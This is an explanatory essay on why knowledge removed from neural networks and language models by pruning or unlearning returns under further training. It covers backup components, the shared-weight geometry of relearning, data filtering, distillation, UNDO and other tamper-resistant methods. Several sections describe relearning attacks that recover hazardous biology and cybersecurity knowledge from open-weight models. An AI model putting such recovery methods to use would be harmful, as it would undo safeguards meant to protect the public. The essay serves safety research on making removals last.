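A backup more likely survives because it has a second function. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads in GPT-2 also copy names in ordinary text, when they aren't replacing another component. Training on that text would maintain them, much as a gene's main function can preserve its backup role. They also discuss a more general possibility, that the running total serves as a draft of the answer and each layer corrects whatever error remains. A later layer would then make up for work missing from an earlier one, without being a dedicated backup. This can't be true of every component, because later layers don't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic kinds of attention head.

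### Pruned concepts that grow back

Regrowth differs from compensation within a single forward pass because further training rebuilds the ability in other parts of the network. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) studied regrowth in small models trained to pick out the names of people, places and organisations. The researchers zeroed the weights of the half of the neurons that responded most strongly to place names. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, this lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915.

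The concept had also moved. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, and after retraining an earlier layer did. The neurons that took over had often responded to related words already. For example, one that used to respond to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese" as well. So the role seems to have passed to neurons that already had a related one, just as a protein from the nitrogen system took over the flagella of *Pseudomonas*. However, the link between the neurons' old and new roles is loose, and Lo and colleagues warn against reading too much into it.

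The speed of the recovery is weak evidence that anything had survived. Lo and colleagues retrained the model on the same labelled examples that had taught it the task, and the original training had taken only three passes. Without a comparison model that had never learned the task, we can't tell whether the retrained model recovered the ability from what survived or learned it again. The method of choosing neurons is also doubtful for DistilGPT2, where removing the supposedly most important half lowered the score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

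### Relearning some facts and recovering others

*Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) describes a kind of recovery that doesn't depend on redundancy. Hinton and Plaut taught a small network 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then damaged that knowledge by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on 50 of the old pairs, the other 50 at first improved almost as quickly. This happened even when they retrained it on only ten. Because the pairs were random, the network couldn't have worked out the other pairs from the retrained ones.

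The reason is easiest to see in a model with two weights, where prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has to learn two facts:

- fact A: for the input (1, 0), the answer is 3
- fact B: for the input (0.6, 0.8), the answer is 5

Only one pair of weights, (3, 4), satisfies both. Suppose a disturbance moves the weights to (4, 5). The model now answers 4 for A, which is 1 too high, and 6.4 for B, which is 1.4 too high. Retraining on B alone subtracts 1.4 times B's input from the weights, which gives (3.16, 3.88). The answer for B is then correct. The answer for A is 3.16, so its error has fallen from 1 to 0.16, although the retraining did not use A.

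In this model, both facts depend on the same two weights, and nothing is duplicated. Disturbing the weights therefore damages both facts, and repairing one fact moves the weights back towards the values that worked for the other.

The recovery isn't guaranteed. If the disturbance had moved the weights to (4, 3), retraining on B would have increased the error on A from 1 to 1.12. But if the disturbance is equally likely to go in any direction, the gains outweigh the losses. When both inputs have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, relearning B reduces the average squared error on A by a share of

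cos² θ

which is 36 per cent here. If the inputs are at right angles, there is no benefit, as Hinton and Plaut noted.

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, extended the argument to linear networks of any size. With two weights and random facts, relearning one fact helps the other with a probability of 0.68. As the network grows, and the number of facts grows in proportion, this probability approaches 1. For a network with n weights that relearns n₂ random facts, the expected gain is

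share of the error removed from the other facts = n₂ / n

When a network with 100 weights relearns 90 facts, its average error on the facts left out falls by 90 per cent. In a network with 1,000 weights, relearning the same 90 facts reduces that error by only 9 per cent. Spare capacity therefore weakens the recovery of the left-out facts, the opposite of what we would expect from the spare-parts explanation.

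Stone and Jupp also proved that relearning some old facts helps memory of the others more than learning new facts of the same kind does. Stone had earlier found a similar effect in people who learned a scrambled keyboard and forgot part of it. Practising some letters improved their memory of the rest, though not every such study has found the effect.

### The direction of the damage

These results assume that forgetting moves the weights in a random direction. Stone and Jupp showed in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* (2008) that the benefit turns into harm if the weights shrink towards zero instead, as they do under weight decay.

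The same two facts show why. If both weights shrink by half, the model answers 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B. Retraining on B adds 2.5 to B's answer and, because the inputs overlap by 0.6, adds 1.5 to A's, which happens to restore A exactly. But if the right answer for A had been −3, the shrunken model would have answered −1.5, and the same retraining would have moved that to 0, doubling the error. Averaged over these two cases, retraining on B raises the squared error on A from 2.25 to 4.5.

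An ability that has faded through disuse should therefore not return in this way, at least in a linear model. If relearning some facts brings back others in a real network, passive decay probably did not hide them.

Unlearning pushes the forgotten answers in a chosen direction, unlike random drift or shrinkage. Suppose the weights start at (3, 4) and unlearning subtracts each fact's input once, moving them to (1.4, 3.2). The answers for A and B are then both 1.6 too low. Retraining on B alone leaves A only 0.64 too low, removing 60 per cent of its error. In the same calculation for 100 facts, with every pair overlapping by 0.25, relearning half of them removes 94 per cent of the error on the rest. Most of the damage lies in the direction the facts have in common, so relearning any reasonably large group of them can reverse it.

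This may be why Deeb and Roger could retrain a model on four groups of facts and recover the fifth. The facts were independent of one another, but the questions had a similar form, so the network probably processed them in overlapping ways. A language model isn't linear, so the 94 per cent figure only illustrates the mechanism.

### Parts that other abilities keep in use

If the damage lies mostly in what the facts have in common, retraining may work even with material that was never forgotten, as long as it uses the same parts of the network. This would explain why Yoon and colleagues could restore forgotten authors' names by training on questions of the same form about authors in the retain set. They compared the gradients and found that training on these questions changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten ones. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning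 Attacks* likewise reports that unlearning mainly alters features of the internal signals that many inputs share.

The return of unlearned abilities resembles pleiotropy more than redundancy, because a forgotten ability uses the same parts of the model as the abilities that remain, with no second set. Training on the retain set maintains the parts used to interpret a question, look up a name and put it into a sentence. Similarly, zebrafish have lost their mouth teeth but have probably kept the machinery for making them because their throat teeth use it.

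The analogy between gene loss and unlearning is inexact. When a species loses a trait, the genes that serve only that trait decay, while genes that also serve other traits survive. Unlearning often seems to do the reverse, disrupting the shared mechanisms that retrieve a fact while leaving much of the fact itself in place. Those mechanisms can't supply an unlearned author's name by themselves, so if the name returns, some information specific to that author must have survived.

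*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) offers direct evidence of such specific traces. It compared facts that a model had learned and then lost with facts it had never been told, using the same people, possible answers and amount of training. The model relearned the lost facts faster in every run. The shared machinery can't account for the difference, since it was equally familiar in both cases.

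The evidence on unlearned facts best fits a combination of distributed storage and shared components, in which the facts remain spread over many weights and retraining repairs the shared parts the model uses to reach them. Shared components have the strongest experimental support, because retraining on retained material alone can bring unlearned facts back. Spare parts have the weakest support. They may help explain why removing a single attention head often does little damage, but none of these experiments shows a dormant duplicate taking over after unlearning. The balance between these explanations may differ for skills such as recognising place names, because related neurons can relearn the task without any record of the old solution.

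### An experiment to separate the explanations

Yoon and colleagues' result doesn't fully distinguish shared components from distributed storage, because questions of the same form also have more similar inputs, and in the geometric argument a larger overlap means more recovery. A better test would independently vary the form of the facts and whether the model had forgotten them.

Researchers could teach a small model three sets of random facts, with A and C sharing a sentence form and B using a different one. They would make the model unlearn A and B while keeping C in the retain set, then retrain separate copies on B, on C, or on new facts in a third form, and test each copy on A. If A returns because of distributed storage, B should help most, because unlearning disturbed A and B together. If it returns because of shared components, C should help most. Retraining on C can only have an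 effect if unlearning made the model's answers to C slightly worse, since a question that the model still answers perfectly produces almost no gradient. A comparison model that had never learned A would show how much of the improvement was new learning.

Testing for redundancy requires examining the network before unlearning. Following Gong and colleagues, researchers would find the components that carry ability A, remove them, and record which others become important as backups. Once A had returned, they would remove the original components again. If the model could still answer by using the recorded backups, those backups had taken over. If it used other components, the ability had regrown elsewhere. If it could no longer answer, retraining had repaired the original components.

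Swapping layers between models could then locate what had survived. *Lost but not erased* (2026) used this method on speech models that had learned German, lost it while learning another language, and then relearned it faster than a comparison model. Swapping the earliest layers, which process sound before the model identifies individual speech sounds, reduced this advantage most. In the experiment with invented facts, the researchers would swap layers between the unlearned model and the one that had never learned A. If the advantage moved with layers that C also depends on, that would suggest it came from shared components. If each swapped layer accounted for a small part of the advantage, the facts themselves were probably spread across the network.

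## What makes a removal last?

If unlearning leaves most of an ability in weights that other abilities also use, more training can bring it back. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies or stop other people from doing that training. The developer can only increase the amount of data and computation that recovery takes.

Bacteria can recover a lost ability more easily when the genes for it are still present. Cooling revived many of the growth abilities that the *E. coli* mutator lines had lost, but it can't revive growth on ribose, because some of the genes for it are gone. Most unlearning resembles the losses that cooling reversed. Even after a deletion, an ability can sometimes return: *Pseudomonas* swam again without *fleQ*, and some yeasts regained galactose genes from other yeasts. How long a removal lasts therefore also depends on what the organism or model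 can use instead.

### Never teaching the capability

The most direct method is to remove the text that teaches a capability from the training data before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

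Their filter has two stages. A keyword search flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, and about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents pass without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selects which flagged documents to remove. The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model. The stricter version of the filter has no classifier and removes every flagged document.

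The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They repeated a little of the filtered text to reach the same total. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model scores each option separately, and the one it finds most probable counts as its answer. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance.

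Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, did about as well as filtering on ordinary questions. It uses adapters to make the model's internal signals on forbidden text perpendicular to the original ones. The two methods differed much more once the researchers trained the models further, for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered topics. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with safeguards added afterwards. Even training on general encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Circuit breaking's fragility is unsurprising, since an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged.

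A filtered model was never taught the subject, except through any text that slipped past the filter, so it serves as the baseline for judging other removals. Its resistance is the difficulty of learning the subject from scratch, which is the most anyone can expect from a removal. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the model's pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't show what a larger or better-chosen collection of text would do.

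O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, so filtering has little downside for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. But it can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, and if the filter misses a topic, the developer has to train again. The researchers also tried, without success, to strengthen the filter by adding misleading biology documents late in pretraining. The models became slightly slower to learn the real facts, but their scores often rose, possibly because the documents made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

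The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if the prompt supplies it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. An outside source supplied what was missing, as with the yeasts that acquired galactose genes. Circuit breaking prevented this because it disturbs how the model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering also gave better protection against some other attacks. But no combination withstood an attack that trained the model further and then supplied the abstract with each question.

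### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Developers who didn't filter their data can use distillation, which trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the first, the teacher. In the experiment with Korean, a student that started from random weights and copied a model never taught Korean learned the language as slowly as that model did. Lee and colleagues then replaced that teacher with one that had gone through ordinary unlearning, the only kind of teacher most developers could have.

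The students relearned Korean and arithmetic more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. This works because the teacher influences the student only through its outputs. Suppose two teachers give the same probabilities on every training text, but one still has Korean in its weights. If their students start from the same random weights and train on the texts in the same order, they will take identical gradient steps and end up identical.

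A network with two weights shows why the copy relearns more slowly. Let

output = g × s

and suppose the right answer is 5, which the network gives with g = 1 and s = 5. Unlearning sets g to 0 and leaves s at 5, so the output is 0. A fresh student that copies this output might end up with g = 0.1 and s = 0. The two networks now behave identically. But each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so one step of retraining raises the first network's output by 125η and the student's by 0.05η, where η is the learning rate. The first network recovers 2,500 times as fast at the start. Further training of the first network to output 0 wouldn't help, because its error is already zero and nothing pushes s away from 5.

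The student inherits anything that still shows in the teacher's outputs, so its quality depends on the teacher's. The arithmetic experiment aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. A teacher trained to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers to multiplication and division problems scored 1.3 per cent on those problems and 80 per cent on addition and subtraction. A teacher made with RMU scored 6.8 and 62 per cent, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

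Training a student from scratch takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, but little of the data has to be labelled. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, and the text for distillation needs none. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and for them, unlearning the teacher first adds little compute.

### Moving away from the original weights

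Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version, UNDO, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random weights

The student then copies the teacher's outputs until it regains at least 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the abilities it should keep. The student starts as the unlearned model if α is 0, and as a fresh network if α and β are both 1. Larger values of α gave more resistance but required more computation. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that retraining needed.

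The amount of random noise, β, mattered much less than α, and even shrinking the weights without adding noise could work. Weight decay also shrinks the weights behind an unused ability. An α of 0.25 without noise leaves three quarters of each weight, the same as about 9,600 steps of weight decay at a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1. Distillation then rebuilds the abilities that show in the teacher's outputs and provides no training signal for the others. UNDO therefore resembles a long period of disuse compressed into a single step. In the two-weight example, an α of 0.6 would reduce s from 5 to 2 and cut the first step of recovery to 16 per cent of its original size.

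The results were less clear on a larger model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights, to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge returned more slowly, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. The researchers attribute these results to the short distillation, which used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

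Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) also work on the weights directly in *From Dormant to Deleted*, whose subtitle is "Tamper-Resistant Unlearning Through Weight-Space Regularization". Regularisation here means an extra term in training that depends on the weights themselves. Distance in weight space could plausibly protect a removal because training can only move so far in a given number of steps:

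distance covered ≤ number of steps × largest step

AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move a weight by about 0.005. If unlearning has moved the weights further than that, 500 steps can't return them to their original values.

But relearning only has to reach some set of weights that has the ability, and there may be one much closer than the original weights. A large distance can also mean very little, as it did for the models trained with evolution strategies. So distance should help only if the change in weights damages what the ability needs. UNDO makes this likely by damaging everything and repairing only the wanted behaviour.

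*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) gradually damages a model by repeatedly blending its weights with random ones. If each round replaces 1 per cent of every weight, 37 per cent of the original remains after 100 rounds. The method is meant to raise the condition number, which is large when a network's training problem is much steeper in some directions than in others. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steepest direction, so it moves very slowly along the shallowest. Networks typically have a higher condition number when new than after training, so moving a model back towards that state should slow relearning. Slower relearning doesn't prove erasure, however, because another training method might cope better with the uneven slopes.

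### Changes that relearning doesn't easily undo

Steep and shallow directions also matter in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, which examines the signals inside the network. For each layer it finds the direction in which the signals for the forget set vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first few directions, the dominant components, account for nearly all the variation. The rest are minor components. For each component, the paper measures

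share recovered = (unlearned position − position after relearning) / (unlearned position − original position)

In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of those changes, but much less of the changes to minor components. The pattern was the same for several unlearning methods and for training with adapters.

A linear approximation of the network gives a reason, which is that training moves fastest in the directions where inputs are large. If σ² is the variance along a component and T the number of relearning steps, then

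share recovered ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. By the time a dominant component has recovered 90 per cent of its change, one with a hundredth of the variance has recovered only 2.3 per cent.

By this formula alone, every component would eventually come back. The paper adds that dominant components carry what many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while minor ones carry what is specific to a single text. When someone retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts, the parts of the gradient that those facts share add up. The parts specific to each fact point in different directions and mostly cancel, so they do little to rebuild a fact left out of the retraining.

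The proposed remedy, minor component unlearning, subtracts the average signal and the top components before calculating the unlearning loss, so training has to act mainly on what is left. The table gives accuracy on held-out facts after retraining on the other 80 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. All the methods in the table start from MLP breaking, which pushes the outputs of the neuron blocks away from their original direction. Two of the additions, CIR and SAM, come from earlier work. CIR removes shared directions from the weight updates, and SAM searches for weights at which small changes make little difference.

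| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| With minor components | 52.0% | 57.5% | 49.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| With CIR and minor components | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Targeting minor components lowers recovery by only one to four percentage points by itself, and by three to nine points when added to CIR. On cybersecurity, CIR with SAM did even better. The combination in the last row reduced general ability only slightly, lowering MMLU from 65.1 per cent to between 63.8 and 64.7. RMU without these additions lowered it to between 45.5 and 56.8.

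A control experiment supports the explanation. On cybersecurity, subtracting 32 middle-ranking or random components instead of the top ones left recovery at about 37 per cent, the same as with CIR alone. The advantage also held when the researchers compared models that had forgotten equally well to begin with, although reaching that point took 208 steps instead of 96. The method also reduced recovery on Gemma 2 and Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba.

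The test sets were small, however, at about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, a held-out fifth of the 203 and 144 available. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer, so it is less erratic than a count of correct answers, but a difference of 5.6 points on 41 questions still equals only about two questions. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with a model that was never taught the material. Its results show that recovery became harder under this particular retraining, but not how much of the knowledge is gone.

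The hardest test in the paper trained each unlearned model to reproduce the original model's internal signals. Cybersecurity accuracy rose to 35.8 per cent with CIR alone and to 28.7 per cent with minor components added. This is a useful stress test but an unlikely attack, because an attacker with the original model wouldn't need to recover anything from the unlearned one.

### Rewarding answers that don't reveal their source

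Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, change the goal of unlearning rather than the part of the network it acts on. Their method, DareU, is for a model fine-tuned on text from several owners, one of whom wants their data removed. They first train a small classifier to tell which owner's text an answer resembles. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that the classifier doesn't trace to the owner who wants their data removed, while a second term keeps answers about the other owners' data close to the original model's.

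One test of DareU used a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights that had learned the answers to TOFU's 4,000 questions about invented authors and had to forget 400 of them. Scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced, from 0 to 1. On the 400 questions, the original model scored 0.908 and a model retrained without them scored 0.381. The retrained model scored above 0 because much of an answer's wording follows from the question. DareU scored 0.407, close to the retrained model, while gradient ascent scored 0.000 and produced only gibberish. On the questions to keep, DareU scored 0.797 and the retrained model 0.917. DareU took 471 seconds, compared with 1,224 for retraining and 31 for gradient ascent.

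The researchers then trained each model on the forgotten questions and plotted how far its score rose. DareU's score rose more slowly than those of models treated with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or training to say "I don't know", but faster than the retrained model's. By this test, DareU hadn't fully erased the data.

Different starting scores make DareU's lead over the other methods hard to interpret. The gradient-ascent model started at zero, so a rise of 0.38 would only bring it to the level of a model that had never seen the answers. It could gain that much by relearning how to write sentences. Comparing DareU with the retrained model is fairer, because they started at nearly the same score. The models had also learned these facts only in fine-tuning, which makes the facts easier to remove.

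### What does it mean to match a retrained model?

Retraining without the forget set is the reference standard because the deleted data can't have influenced the new weights. Any information the retrained model contains about the subject must come from other data. But Lu and colleagues cite a cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, and "retraining" in their experiments repeats only the fine-tuning.

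Researchers disagree about what an unlearned model should match. Ren and colleagues define the task as finding

the output probabilities closest to those of the retrained model

Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would pass under this definition, so a stricter standard would require the two models to stay alike under the same further training. Even then, a perfect match is impossible, because retraining twice with different random choices produces slightly different models. In three runs, the retrained models' scores on the forgotten questions had a standard deviation of 0.004. DareU's score was 0.026 from their average, which is close but outside that spread.

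The retrained model also shows why unlearning shouldn't aim to make every forgotten answer as unlikely as possible. Lu and colleagues found that this model gave some correct answers a much higher probability than others, depending on how well the remaining data explained them. When asked which book most clearly showed a fictional author's family background, it made up a title.

In another experiment, they added paraphrases of the 400 forgotten questions and answers to the data the model was supposed to keep. The retrained model's score on the forgotten questions rose from 0.381 to 0.559, because it could learn the same facts from the paraphrases. DareU scored 0.453, so it had suppressed more than deleting the data would have. A model given only one more round of training on the retained data scored 0.599, which is closer to the retrained model's score.

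Whether DareU did worse here depends on the purpose of the removal. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes removing the influence of particular documents from removing knowledge of a subject. When someone withdraws their documents, the right standard is a model retrained without them, because that person has no claim on what the model learned from other people's documents. That standard can be wrong for dangerous knowledge, because the retrained model may have learned the same thing from text outside the forget set. The standard then has to be a model trained without any text that teaches the subject.

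Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge. That is reasonable for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but much less so for one whose weights are public, because anyone can retrain it.

For removing documents, Rezaei and colleagues approximate retraining with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before it saw the documents. They train the checkpoint on the forget set, measure how its weights change, and subtract a multiple of that change from the final model:

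unlearned weights = final weights − α × (checkpoint after training on the forget set − checkpoint)

The computation required depends on the size of the forget set, not the whole training set. The resulting model reportedly often behaves more like a retrained model than those produced by other methods, even when the checkpoint comes from hundreds of billions of tokens before the documents appeared. The method depends on the documents changing the weights in much the same way at both stages, which becomes less likely the more the model has learned in between. Similar behaviour also doesn't show that the model would relearn at the same speed as a retrained one.

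O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and their unfiltered models, which makes a stricter comparison practical. Researchers can apply any unlearning method to an unfiltered model, give it and a filtered one the same further training, and see whether the unlearned model learns the removed knowledge faster. The filtered model is an imperfect reference because the stricter filter removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, including some harmless ones. But it has 6.9 billion weights and was taught almost none of the target knowledge, which the unfiltered model learned in pretraining.
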